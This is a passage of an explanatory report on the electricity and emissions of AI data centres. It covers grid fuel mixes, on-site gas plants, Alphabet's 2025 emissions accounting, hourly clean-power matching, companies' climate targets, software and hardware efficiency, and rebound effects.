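Coal and gas generate more than half of the electricity that the world's data centres use, and data centres in the United States are relying more on gas. Companies can report much lower emissions than this mix suggests, because they may count the clean power they have contracted for rather than the power their local grid supplied. Alphabet, Google's parent company, emitted about 31 million tonnes of CO2e in 2025 by one standard method and about 19 million by another.

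### The fuel mix

The IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, from April 2025, estimates the mix of power that data centres physically use, regardless of their power contracts. It adds generation on their own sites to power from the grid, which it assumes has the same mix as the local electricity system.

| Share of data centres' electricity | Coal | Gas | Renewables | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | about 30% | 26% | 27% | 15% |
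| United States | about 15% | over 40% | 24% | about 20% |
| China | nearly 70% | very little | nearly 20% | nearly 10% |

The IEA had expected gas to add over 130 TWh a year in the United States by 2030 and renewables to add 110 TWh, which would have put gas at a little under half of the total. Its newest outlook puts gas at around 60% in 2030. US policy has changed since the earlier forecast. Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power* reports that the Trump administration is phasing out tax credits for renewables, and that the IEA has cut its forecast for new American wind and solar. The agency expects the United States to invest more than China in fossil-fuelled power plants in 2026, partly because of demand from AI.

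China's data centres depend on coal because most of them are in the east. The government wants more of them in the west, where wind and solar power are plentiful, and some provinces require new data centres to have renewable generation alongside them. The newest outlook projects that coal's share of the power for AI data centres will fall to nearly half by 2030. At typical emission rates, power that is half coal emits about twice as much per kWh as power that is 60% gas. In Europe, renewables and nuclear should supply 85% of the power by 2030. If gas supplied the rest, average emissions would be about 60 g/kWh.

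Faster growth would make the electricity mix dirtier. In the IEA's high-growth case, fossil fuels supply nearly half of the electricity added by 2030, compared with just over 40% in its central case. Developers would also build more wind and solar, but long queues for grid connections would limit how much could reach customers in time.

### Gas plants on site

Developers build their own gas plants mainly because they can't get a grid connection soon enough. Even approved data centres can wait years for one, and Fortune reports that a plant on the customer's side of the meter doesn't need permission from the utility or the grid operator. Hausfather (2026) writes in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* that developers would generally prefer the grid, since running their own plant costs more and requires spare generators.

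Estimates of planned capacity vary widely. According to Tech Newsday, Global Energy Monitor found nearly 100 GW of on-site gas capacity in development in the United States at the start of 2026, up from 4 GW two years earlier. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), puts the pipeline at 47 GW, some of it only proposed. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW will be operating by 2030, about a third to a little over half of that pipeline.

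Not all of this capacity would be in use at once, because on-site plants need 30% to 70% extra capacity by the IEA's calculation. Some of the extra is needed because AI servers' power demand can repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. A large grid spreads such swings over many power plants, but an isolated site has to handle them with its own generators and batteries.

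After allowing for spare capacity, 15 to 27 GW of gas plants could serve about 9 to 21 GW of demand. If the computers ran at full power all year, they would use roughly 80 to 180 TWh, or 8% to 19% of the electricity the IEA projects all data centres will use in 2030. Most of the growth in demand would still depend on the grid.

On-site plants tend to be inefficient. Hausfather compared their emissions with those of grid power, including methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines or passes through engines unburnt. Piston engines emit about 740 g of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, and simple-cycle turbines, which waste the heat in their exhaust, emit about 705 g. These rates are 63% to 80% higher than the averages for the US grid and two large regional grids. Without methane, they are 31% to 63% higher.

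Fuel cells and combined-cycle plants, which use exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, would emit only 7% to 10% more than the US average. But combined-cycle plants take longer to build, and turbines of every kind are scarce. Hausfather cites data from the research firm Cleanview in which simple-cycle turbines make up around 46% of planned off-grid capacity, engines 34%, fuel cells 14% and combined-cycle plants almost nothing. These shares could change a lot, because the equipment is known for only about 30% of the planned capacity.

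A data centre that joins the grid may add more emissions than the grid average implies, but the case against on-site engines still holds. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal generates nearly 60% of the power, engines and simple turbines emit about as much as the local grid, but 55% to 64% more than a new combined-cycle plant connected to it. In the other six data centre hotspots that Hausfather checked, they emit 36% to 95% more than the local grid average. If the IEA's 15 to 27 GW consisted of such machines and the computers ran constantly at full power, emissions would be about 25 to 55 million tonnes a year higher than with average US grid power.

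The difference will likely widen because a gas plant on the grid can run less as more wind and solar plants open, while an off-grid plant has to keep running unless its owner adds renewables or connects it to the grid.

Feldscher (2026) describes hundreds of huge data centres under construction in the United States, along with gas plants to run them, and warns of hundreds of millions of tons of emissions in the coming years in *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers*, an article from Harvard's public health school. Emissions could reach that level even if developers build only part of what they have announced. At Bloomberg's rate, the IEA's 15 to 27 GW would emit 200 million tonnes within about three to five years.

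The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, made a broader estimate that covered all announced data centres with on-site gas power. Wittenberg (2026), in *US data center power plants' emissions could rival Australia's, report says*, reports that their emissions could match Australia's. Cancelled projects would affect this estimate more than a narrower one, because developers had started work on only about a fifth of such projects when the IEA checked.

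### Nuclear, storage and renewable contracts

The companies building gas plants are also the largest corporate buyers of clean power. They usually buy it through power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts for the output of a particular plant. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) reports that the technology sector signed around 40% of the world's corporate agreements for renewable power in 2025. Data centre companies' agreements now cover electricity equal to almost half of the sector's consumption, but renewables physically supply only about 27% of that consumption. A company can pay for a wind farm's output, but the electricity goes to whoever is using the grid at the time, and the company's data centre draws on the same grid as its neighbours.

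Agreements with developers of small modular nuclear reactors, which are meant to be quicker to build than full-size ones, rose from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. If all 45 GW ran 90% of the time, they would generate about 355 TWh a year, over a third of the electricity that the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. But the agreements are conditional, so most of the reactors may never be built, and Spencer and Singh expect the first only around 2030. Companies have also contracted for power from existing reactors, which adds supply only if the reactor would otherwise have closed or stayed shut.

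Data centres worldwide may have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, mostly to smooth out sudden swings in demand. A large enough battery can also store solar power for the evening. It reduces emissions only if the power that charges it is cleaner than the power it replaces.

### Alphabet's 2025 accounts

The GHG Protocol has two methods for counting Scope 2 emissions, which come from the energy a company buys. The location-based method uses the local grid's average emissions, while the market-based method uses the company's energy contracts and certificates, so power from a contracted wind farm counts as zero emissions. If a company uses 100 GWh on a 400 g/kWh grid, its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If it holds certificates for 80 GWh of wind power, its market-based emissions are 8,000 tonnes.

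Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* contains Alphabet's figures for 2025. The accountants did a limited review, much less thorough than a full audit, and found nothing that needed a material change. The figures cover the whole company, including YouTube, search, offices and phones. Alphabet gives no separate figure for AI.

| Alphabet, 2025 | Million tonnes CO2e |
|---|---|
| Scope 1 (mainly fuel and refrigerants) | 0.09 |
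| Scope 2, location-based | 15.15 |
| Scope 2, market-based | 2.82 |
| Scope 3 (supply chain and other indirect emissions) | 15.95 |
| Total with location-based Scope 2 | 31.2 |
| Total with market-based Scope 2 | 18.8 |
| Google's "ambition-based" count | about 14.5 |

The total of 31.2 million tonnes is the best of the three for judging the pollution associated with Alphabet's activities. It rises when Alphabet uses more electricity and falls when local grids get cleaner, but signing a contract does not directly change it. It is probably a little too low, because Alphabet used the market-based method for the part of Scope 3 that covers producing and transporting the fuel power stations burn.

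Alphabet's total of 18.8 million tonnes excludes electricity covered by its clean-power contracts. A total calculated this way helps check whether a company has bought as much clean power as it promised, but it can fall even as the company's data centres draw more power from gas plants.

*Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) explains the lowest count, which Google uses to track progress towards its own climate goals. To calculate it, Google leaves some activities out of Scope 3 and subtracts purchases that the GHG Protocol doesn't yet recognise. Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, writes that efficiency and clean power avoided over 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, and that the footprint would otherwise have been five times as large. The avoided emissions are therefore four times the footprint, which makes the footprint about 14.5 million tonnes.

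The 58 million tonnes come from comparing Google with a hypothetical version of the company. Contracts lowered Scope 2 emissions by only 12.3 million tonnes, so most of the rest probably comes from assuming that Google would have done the same computing with less efficient chips and software. If its computing had been that inefficient, Google might well have done less of it.

Alphabet's Scope 3 emissions now exceed its emissions from electricity, even by the location-based count. More than half of them, 9.0 million tonnes, come from capital goods such as servers and buildings and, to a small extent, from the use of products Google has sold. These figures are also the least certain in the accounts, because data from suppliers covers only about 7% of the emissions from capital goods. Alphabet estimates the rest from models of typical components, its own construction data and its spending.

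Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025, while its operational emissions (Scope 1 plus market-based Scope 2) fell by 2%. Brandt takes this as proof that a company can grow without its carbon footprint growing, but the location-based figure doesn't support that conclusion. At an unchanged grid carbon intensity, using 37% more electricity would have added about 4 million tonnes to that figure, more than all of Alphabet's market-based Scope 2 emissions. Supply chain emissions, which the operational figure leaves out, rose by 25%.

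### North America and Asia Pacific

Contracts remove nearly all of Alphabet's reported electricity emissions in North America and very little in Asia.

| Region | Location-based Scope 2 (million tonnes) | Market-based Scope 2 (million tonnes) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.67 | 0.78 | 93% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.10 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.01 | 89% |
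| Asia Pacific | 2.25 | 1.88 | 16% |

Based on grid averages, Alphabet's North American sites are responsible for five times the electricity emissions of its Asia Pacific sites. Asia Pacific accounts for 15% of the location-based total but 67% of the market-based total, so the market-based figures alone would wrongly suggest that most of these emissions come from Asia.

Alphabet also reports that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable power, for the ninth year running. It can report both this and 2.8 million tonnes of market-based emissions because it calculates the 100% globally. In a global calculation, extra wind power in America can make up for a shortfall in Asia, but under the GHG Protocol's rules it can't reduce the emissions reported for Asia. Alphabet's calculation also counts renewable power already on the grids where its sites are.

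Clean power is harder to buy in much of Asia. Brandt says the grids that Google's Asian suppliers use lack clean electricity because of scarce land, high construction costs and regulation. Many chip-making emissions therefore come from the same kind of grid as Alphabet's remaining Scope 2 emissions, and a contract for a solar farm in Texas doesn't reduce either of them.

### Does a contract cause a clean plant to be built?

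Alphabet's contracts and certificates cut its reported emissions in North America by 10.9 million tonnes. Actual emissions fall by that much only if the power plants it buys from would not have existed without Alphabet and if they replace power as dirty as the grid average. If half of them would have gone ahead with another buyer, the real cut would be closer to 5.4 million tonnes, but Alphabet would still report 10.9 million.

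How many of these projects would have been built without a technology company's contract depends on why other projects are failing. Banks lend more readily to a wind farm that has a buyer for the next 15 years, so a contract may decide whether developers build when they can't otherwise raise money. This is more often the case once tax credits disappear. If developers are instead queueing for limited grid connections, a contracted solar farm may take the place of another one. The IEA attributes most of the growth in data centres' renewable supply to the general spread of wind and solar across power systems, and says technology companies' contracts finance some of it.

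A contract signed before construction is more likely to add a plant than one signed with a plant that is already running. A certificate bought separately from the power is the least likely to add one, since the owner of an old dam can sell it without changing anything. Two companies may also count the same clean power. Alphabet acknowledges that this may happen in its accounts outside Europe, where it has no data that removes other buyers' contracted renewables from the grid average.

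Google has a better case than most companies because it signed agreements in 2025 for over 12 GW of what it calls net-new clean energy. That is enough to supply a country the size of Greece, which uses about 48 TWh a year, more than the 44 TWh of energy Alphabet used in 2025. But if Alphabet's use grows 37% a year, it will rise by nearly 39 TWh in two years, and many of the new plants will take longer than that to open. The 12 GW also includes storage agreements, and some of the projects may fall through.

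### The dispute over hourly matching

Google wants companies to match their electricity use with clean power hour by hour. Amazon and Meta prefer looser matching, or credit for the emissions their clean-power projects avoid elsewhere. The choice of method can make a very large difference to the reported emissions of a data centre that relies on solar power.

A hypothetical data centre draws a constant 100 MW, or 2,400 MWh a day, from a grid that emits 400 g/kWh. Its owner contracts with a solar farm that generates the same amount each day, all within eight daylight hours. The farm produces three times what the data centre uses during those hours and nothing during the other 16.

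| Accounting method | Reported emissions per day (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Location-based | 960 |
| Market-based, annual matching | 0 |
| Market-based, hourly matching | 640 |
| Avoided-emissions credit, solar replaces power at 600 g/kWh | −480 |
| Avoided-emissions credit, solar replaces power at 100 g/kWh | 720 |

Annual matching gives zero because the solar farm generates as much electricity each day as the data centre uses. Hourly matching counts solar power only against the 800 MWh that the data centre used while the sun was shining. The last two rows subtract the emissions avoided by the solar farm from the location-based figure. The amount avoided depends on which plants the farm displaced.

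Supporters of hourly matching argue that annual accounts hide the gas burnt at night. A company that has to cover every hour gains little from another solar farm, so it has a reason to pay for batteries, geothermal plants or reactors. A grid also needs these as it gets closer to running without fossil fuels. Opponents reply that the rule would be expensive and that many companies would respond by buying less clean power, especially where round-the-clock supply is scarce. They argue that a dollar spent on a solar farm in a coal-heavy region does more good than one spent covering the last few unmatched hours in California.

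Opponents of hourly matching are right that location matters and that the method gives no extra credit for replacing coal. But the avoided-emissions credits they propose depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the project, which no meter can measure. Gagnon and Cole's comparison of emissions rates showed how far such estimates can differ. In the example, changing only this estimate moves the result from 480 tonnes below zero to 720 tonnes above it. The companies that would benefit from a high estimate would also have a say in choosing the method. Reporting avoided emissions on a separate line would let a company show the value of a good project without using it to cancel emissions from its own electricity.

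In October 2025, the GHG Protocol opened a consultation on draft Scope 2 rules that leaned towards Google's position. Companies using the market-based method would have to match their consumption hourly with plants that could plausibly deliver power to them. The consultation closed at the end of January 2026, and the organisation planned to publish a final standard in 2027, so Alphabet's accounts for 2025 follow the old rules. If contracts had covered 70% of its consumption hour by hour, its market-based emissions would have been about 4.5 million tonnes instead of 2.8 million.

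Google's own accounting is less strict than its position in this dispute. In its ambition-based count, Google subtracts market purchases from supply chain emissions in ways that go beyond the GHG Protocol's current rules.

### The companies' targets

The four largest buyers set their main climate goals around the start of the decade, before the generative AI boom. The table shows those goals and how much each company's total emissions rose over roughly the first five years.

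| Company | Increase in emissions | Main goal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | nearly 50% | Net zero and round-the-clock clean power by 2030 | Keeps both goals but describes them as "moonshots" |
| Microsoft | more than 23% | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | Keeps the goal, which it calls a "marathon, not a sprint" |
| Amazon | 33% | Net zero by 2040 | Has added a target for the carbon intensity of its electricity |
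| Meta | more than 60% | Net zero by 2030 | Is reviewing the goal |

These percentages don't rank the companies fairly, because the companies use different base years and include different emissions, but none of the companies' emissions have fallen. Brandt writes that the emissions Google avoided in 2025 were seven times its 2019 footprint, which implies that the footprint was roughly 8 million tonnes. Google's emissions have therefore risen by well over half since 2019, its base year, even by the count it prefers. Brandt concedes that the goals are "getting harder" to reach because Google is building AI infrastructure faster than grids are getting cleaner.

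Amazon's new target is to cut the carbon intensity of the electricity it uses by 65% between 2019 and 2030. The company took the figure from an IEA scenario in which the world reaches net zero. In *How Amazon’s new climate target helps its fossil fuel expansion frenzy*, Joshi (2026) estimates that Amazon had already met the target in 2021, and suspects that the company wants room for emissions from new gas plants. The date is uncertain because Amazon publishes so little that Joshi had to make assumptions.

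Whatever its date, Amazon's intensity target is a problem because it limits emissions per kilowatt-hour but not total electricity use. With a 65% cut in intensity, total emissions from electricity fall only if Amazon uses less than 2.9 times as much electricity as in 2019. If it used five times as much, it could meet the target exactly and still emit 75% more. Amazon's 2040 goal covers its total emissions, but the deadline is ten years later.

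Gas plants will make all of these targets harder to meet, in both reported and actual emissions. Microsoft has an agreement with the oil company Chevron for a gas plant, and Tech Newsday links Meta to several gas projects in Ohio and Louisiana that could together emit millions of tonnes a year. When a company owns or controls such a plant, the emissions fall under Scope 1, which clean-power contracts can't reduce. A 1 GW plant running at typical rates would emit about 2.5 million tonnes a year, which is 29 times Alphabet's current Scope 1 emissions and enough to nearly double the operational emissions that Google reported as falling. If another firm owned the plant and sold the power to the data centre, the same emissions would count as Scope 2, and the data centre company might be able to offset them with wind farm certificates.

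## Does more efficient software lower the total?

Better software can cut the energy needed for an AI task several-fold. It has not lowered AI's total electricity use, because companies have served more requests and run more demanding tasks. It is less clear whether efficiency caused that growth or only offset part of it.

### Reading the model less often

For each token a language model writes, reading the model's parameters from memory takes far more energy than the arithmetic. On one Nvidia chip, reading a byte takes about 93 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an arithmetic operation about 0.5, according to *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026). A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Reading it once takes about 13 joules, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.07. Most software measures therefore save energy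 by reading fewer bytes or producing more tokens per reading.

Batching processes many requests together, so they share each reading of the model's weights from memory. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models on two generations of Nvidia chips and found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. The saving levels off as the chip gets busy. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that increasing the batch from 32 requests to 256 saved about 25% on a 70-billion-parameter model. Larger batches also make users wait slightly longer for each token. Large services already batch their requests, so they have less to gain than a company running its own lightly used model.

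A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Chung and colleagues found that one such model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, used 3.56 times less energy per token than a conventional model with 32 billion. The result depends on which models are compared. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, to a conventional model with 1 billion. On a small computer made for robots and other devices, the mixture-of-experts model used about 2.1 times as much energy per token.

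Batching saves less energy in mixture-of-experts models, because different requests use different experts and the chip has to read all of them. Pina and De Silva (2026), in *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing*, steered the requests in a batch towards the same experts, which cut energy use per token by 12% to 18% with little change in benchmark scores.

Storing each parameter at lower numerical precision, in 8 bits instead of 16, halves the bytes the chip has to read but adds the work of converting between formats. In tests by Chung and colleagues, 8-bit models used a median of 11% less energy in batches of 65 to 256 requests and 30% more in batches of 8 to 16. *TokenPowerBench* reports an energy saving of roughly 30% on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

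In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one reading of its weights. The large model keeps only the tokens before the first one it rejects, so the energy spent on the rest is wasted. Ma and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the best drafting method for each cut energy use by a median of 54% when the chip handled one request at a time. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the saving fell from 54% to 18% as the batch grew to 64 requests, because batching already lets many requests share each reading of the weights. Some mixture-of-experts models saved more in larger batches. A poorly chosen drafting method could increase energy use.

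These tests used requests for computer code, which is easier to draft than conversation. Faster answers do not always save energy. In *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026), two drafting methods made a 13-billion-parameter model faster but increased its energy use.

Multiplying all these savings together would greatly overstate the total saving, because batching and drafting save some of the same energy, and 8-bit numbers reliably save energy only in large batches.

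### Using a smaller model

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) measured the energy used by the whole process, including the teacher's work. Distilling a 1-billion-parameter student took about 17 kWh, compared with 7 kWh for ordinary fine-tuning (further training on existing examples), and produced a model of almost the same quality. Students learned slightly faster from the teacher's outputs, so distillation would match fine-tuning's energy use if developers reused those outputs for about ten students of that size.

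The larger saving comes later, if the small model replaces a bigger one. Lambert and Luccioni measured 0.68 joules per token for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.44 for one with 13 billion. But their distilled 7-billion-parameter models scored well below the ordinary 13-billion-parameter one, so they could not fully replace it.

Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, calculated how much use a distilled translation model needs before the emissions it saves offset those from making it. With batching, the break-even point ranged from about 0.3 billion to 3.75 billion tokens, counting the emissions from training the teacher model. A popular chatbot can generate that many tokens in a day, but a small organisation's translation tool might never generate that many.

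Another approach is to keep several models and send each request to the smallest one that can handle it. Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, give the example of a school maths question that a tiny model answered correctly using 82 joules. A reasoning model 16 times the size used 2,864 joules to reach the same answer. The difficulty is knowing in advance which questions are easy. They tested several routers, programs that choose a model for each question, on 913 questions:

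| Method | Correct answers | Joules per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest model | 18.9% | 92 |
| Always one 7-billion-parameter model | 64.0% | 282 |
| The team's own trained router | 60.9% | 1,692 |
| Router that compares similar past questions | 79.0% | 3,698 |
| Always a mid-sized reasoning model | 79.1% | 4,128 |
| Always the largest model | 73.5% | 5,112 |

The router that compared similar questions matched the mid-sized reasoning model with about 10% less energy. The team's own router did worse than the 7-billion-parameter model and used six times as much energy, although that model did badly on one of the seven sets of questions. The table omits the routers' own energy use. On this test, picking one suitable model mattered more than routing.

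Savings look larger when compared with using a large model for everything. *Sustainable LLM Inference using Context-Aware Model Switching* (2026) reports a saving of over 67% on a single computer, while keeping over 93% of the large model's response quality. *Small is Sufficient* (2025) estimates that choosing suitable models could have cut AI's worldwide energy use in 2025 by 27.8%, or 31.9 TWh. This is a potential saving, which would hold only if companies did not fill the freed chips with other work. The IEA (2026) notes that competition and users' expectations push companies to offer more capable models than many tasks need.

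### Training with less computation

Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with a margin of error from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

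Developers have mostly used these efficiency gains to train better models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A developer who trains with five times as much computation and 2.7 times the efficiency gets a result that would have needed 13.5 times as much computation a year earlier. If the developer had only matched the old model's performance, training would have taken 63% less computation than before.

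Past progress may also be a poor guide to the future, because a few large changes account for most of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 scales, counted logarithmically, to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small models also gained much less, perhaps only twentyfold over a decade, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold for large ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much more capable models became each year for a fixed amount of training computation, and its highest estimate is 16 times its lowest.

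Falling prices are an even less reliable measure of energy savings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of a given level of capability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, partly because of better chips and changes in pricing. Some of the fall also came from using more computation in training. Developers can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by training it with 10 to 100 times as much, which moves some of the energy use from inference to training.

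### Moving work to cleaner hours and places

Carbon-aware scheduling is meant to cut emissions without cutting electricity use. A 100 MWh job emits 45 tonnes on a grid at 450 g/kWh and 25 tonnes on one at 250 g/kWh, so moving it to the cleaner grid saves 20 tonnes by this calculation.

Google combines hourly forecasts of grid emissions with forecasts of its own computing needs, then moves flexible jobs to cleaner hours or to other data centres. Electricity Maps' *Google data centers shift their computations to cleaner times and locations* lists AI training, data analysis and batch processing among the jobs that can move. Electricity Maps sells Google the forecasts, and its account gives no measured saving. A chatbot's reply cannot wait until cleaner electricity is available, though another data centre could answer if it had the model and spare chips.

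Waiting can be very expensive. With the power draw and overhead assumed earlier for a large training run, 100 MWh is about 65,000 accelerator-hours. Leaving the chips idle for that long would cost $97,000 to $195,000 at Epoch AI's prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, or roughly $5,000 to $10,000 for each tonne saved. The idle chips would also draw some power, and the idle time would account for another 1.4 tonnes of embodied emissions at the rate for Google's TPU v5p.

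An operator that delays a job until the grid is cleaner can avoid leaving chips idle by running another job in the meantime. But the data centre then draws as much power while the grid is dirty as it did before, so rearranging the jobs saves almost no emissions. Scheduling cuts emissions only if the site uses less power during those hours, which requires spare chips at another time or place.

The 20-tonne saving is also based on average emissions, and moving a job can raise emissions even when the averages predict a saving. Suppose the 450 g/kWh grid would meet the job's demand with a gas plant emitting 400 g/kWh, while the 250 g/kWh grid, whose dams have no power to spare, would use a coal plant emitting 1,000 g/kWh. Moving the job to the second grid would then add 60 tonnes. Moving a job to a different hour on the same grid can also raise emissions this way, and the negative correlation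 that Sukprasert and colleagues found across 65 regions suggests that this is common. The short-run marginal rate is the better guide for a job lasting a few hours. A company that moves work to the same region every day for years should use the long-run rate.

### Cutting demand at grid peaks

Some data centres can also slow down when the grid is short of power. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) describes a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, in which software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours during peak demand. The software slowed or paused flexible jobs and kept the others within agreed limits on performance.

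A 100 MW data centre that did the same would postpone 75 MWh of use. If the peak power came from simple gas turbines at 705 g/kWh and the work ran later on power at 400 g/kWh, the delay would save about 23 tonnes of emissions. Peaks occur in relatively few hours of the year, so the direct saving is small.

The effect on construction could be larger. The IEA suggests that grid operators offer faster connections to data centres that agree to cut demand when asked. A developer who gets a faster connection may not need an on-site gas plant, which would usually emit more than the grid. But faster connections also let companies open more data centres sooner, so these agreements could raise total emissions.

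### Did the number of tasks rise fifteenfold?

The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google's 33-fold reduction for its median prompt is one example. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If both figures applied to the same tasks, the number of tasks would have risen about fifteenfold (1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15).

This calculation is only an illustration, because people are also changing what they ask AI to do. The IEA's estimates range from 0.05 Wh of GPU electricity for a text answer from a medium-sized model to 50 Wh for an agent that uses reasoning. Suppose that users send 1,000 text prompts in the first year at 1 Wh each, or 1,000 Wh in total. In the second year, a text prompt takes 0.1 Wh, and some users also give agents tasks that take 10 Wh each. Total use would reach 1,500 Wh if users sent 15,000 text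 prompts, but also if they sent 1,000 prompts and gave agents 140 tasks, which is only 14% more requests than in the first year. The 50% increase also includes electricity for training and experiments, which users didn't request.

Heavier tasks can also make energy-saving measures such as batching less effective. Chung and colleagues ran the same 32-billion-parameter model on conversation and on reasoning problems. The reasoning answers were 11 times as long and took up so much memory that only a quarter as many requests fitted in a batch. Each token therefore used about twice as much energy, and each answer used 23 times as much.

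### Did efficiency cause the growth?

Researchers express the rebound effect, the extra use that greater efficiency causes, as a percentage of the expected saving. If a measure is expected to save 100 kWh but extra use consumes 40 kWh, the rebound is 40%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total use rises. Economists call this Jevons' paradox after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

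The effect on total energy use depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. If energy use and price per task both fall tenfold, total energy use halves if people run five times as many tasks and doubles if they run twenty times as many. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts a strong response, with developers putting even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency into deeper reasoning and wider use.

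Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, consider it highly plausible that efficiency will increase AI's total use of resources. They point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though chips and data centres had become more efficient. Efficiency did not stop this growth, but it may not have caused it either, because models also became more capable and investors paid for new data centres in the hope of future profits. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts of soaring electricity use during the dot-com boom proved wrong, partly because forecasters underestimated efficiency gains.

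One reply, probably true up to a point, is that demand would have grown anyway, so emissions would be even higher without efficiency gains. The IEA's April 2026 projections imply that AI-focused data centres used about 150 TWh in 2025, somewhat less than the 180 TWh implied by its chatbot calculation. If every task had needed ten times as much energy, they would have used about 1,500 TWh, roughly three times what all data centres used that year. Companies could not have obtained or paid for that much power, so many of the tasks would never have run. Without the efficiency gains, emissions would probably have been higher than if use had stayed flat, but far less than ten times the actual figure.

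A reader commenting on Masley's *Jevons' Paradox* raises a different objection, that power accounts for only about 10% of computing costs, so saving electricity barely changes the price of AI and should cause little extra use. That is a good argument about better cooling, which saves little besides electricity. But batching and smaller models also let each chip do more work, which reduces the other 90% of the cost too, so the rebound from better software is likely to be larger.

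Masley replies that an industry's emissions matter less than the world's. Cheaper solar panels led to more emissions from making panels, but the panels prevented far more. The comparison works for AI only if the extra use also prevents more emissions than it causes. Masley also cites a 2021 review that found a typical economy-wide rebound of 50% to 60%, which would leave about half of the saving. The review covered energy efficiency in general, so it is weak evidence about a service whose uses are changing as fast as AI's.

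AI companies could test the rebound directly. When better software makes a model cheaper to run without changing its abilities, a company can cut the price and compare use before and after. It would need to publish the number and type of tasks as well as the energy per task, because a shift to heavier work might not show up in an average.

For now, the shortage of power may matter more than the response to prices. Ma and colleagues cite a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI is limited by data centre power, not money or floor space. A company in that position uses all the power it can get, and better software lets it generate more tokens with the same power. Its electricity use would fall only if it ran out of profitable work for its chips. Higher earnings from each megawatt also give it a reason to build more data centres. Even with large efficiency gains, the IEA projects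 that AI-focused data centres will use about 465 TWh in 2030.

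## How far can better hardware go?

Leading AI accelerators do about 40% more arithmetic per joule each year, which halves the energy for a fixed amount of work every two years. Better cooling can save much less, because AI data centres in the United States already use only about an eighth of their electricity for cooling and other overheads. Making newer chips also causes more emissions than making older ones, and on a very clean grid a new chip may take years to offset those emissions by using less electricity.

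### Where a chip's energy goes

An accelerator uses energy to do arithmetic, move numbers between its memory and its circuits, and exchange data with other chips. It also draws power when idle. Reading memory takes far more energy than arithmetic, so designers try to use each number many times once the chip has fetched it.

Google's TPUs do this with a systolic array, a grid of multipliers. Numbers enter at the edge and pass from one multiplier to the next, so one fetch serves a whole row. The first TPU for training had grids of 128 by 128. Ironwood, from 2025, has grids of 256 by 256, with four times as many multipliers but only twice as many numbers to feed in at the edges. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, rank the systolic array as the most important of the design choices that have lasted. Transformers, which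 now make up 74% of the work on Google's training chips, also consist mostly of large multiplications, so these specialised chips have not gone out of date as AI models changed, as sceptics had expected they would.

When a chip processes data in large batches, number formats with fewer bits save energy because the chip moves less data and can use smaller multipliers. Google's Ironwood chip can do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

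Designers have also moved memory closer to the processor. High-bandwidth memory is stacked in the same package, so data travel a few millimetres instead of across a circuit board. Ironwood has 12 times as much of this memory as the first training TPU. More memory also allows larger batches. In one test by Chung and colleagues, one GPU could hold 64 requests to a 120-billion-parameter model at once, while two GPUs could hold 2,048 and used less energy for the same work.

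Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40% of the power in a data centre built around Nvidia's GB200 system and running at full load. Other server components use 22%, network and management equipment 9%, and cooling and other building overheads 29%. The 29% figure is for peak conditions, and the average over a year is much lower.

### Peak figures and real work

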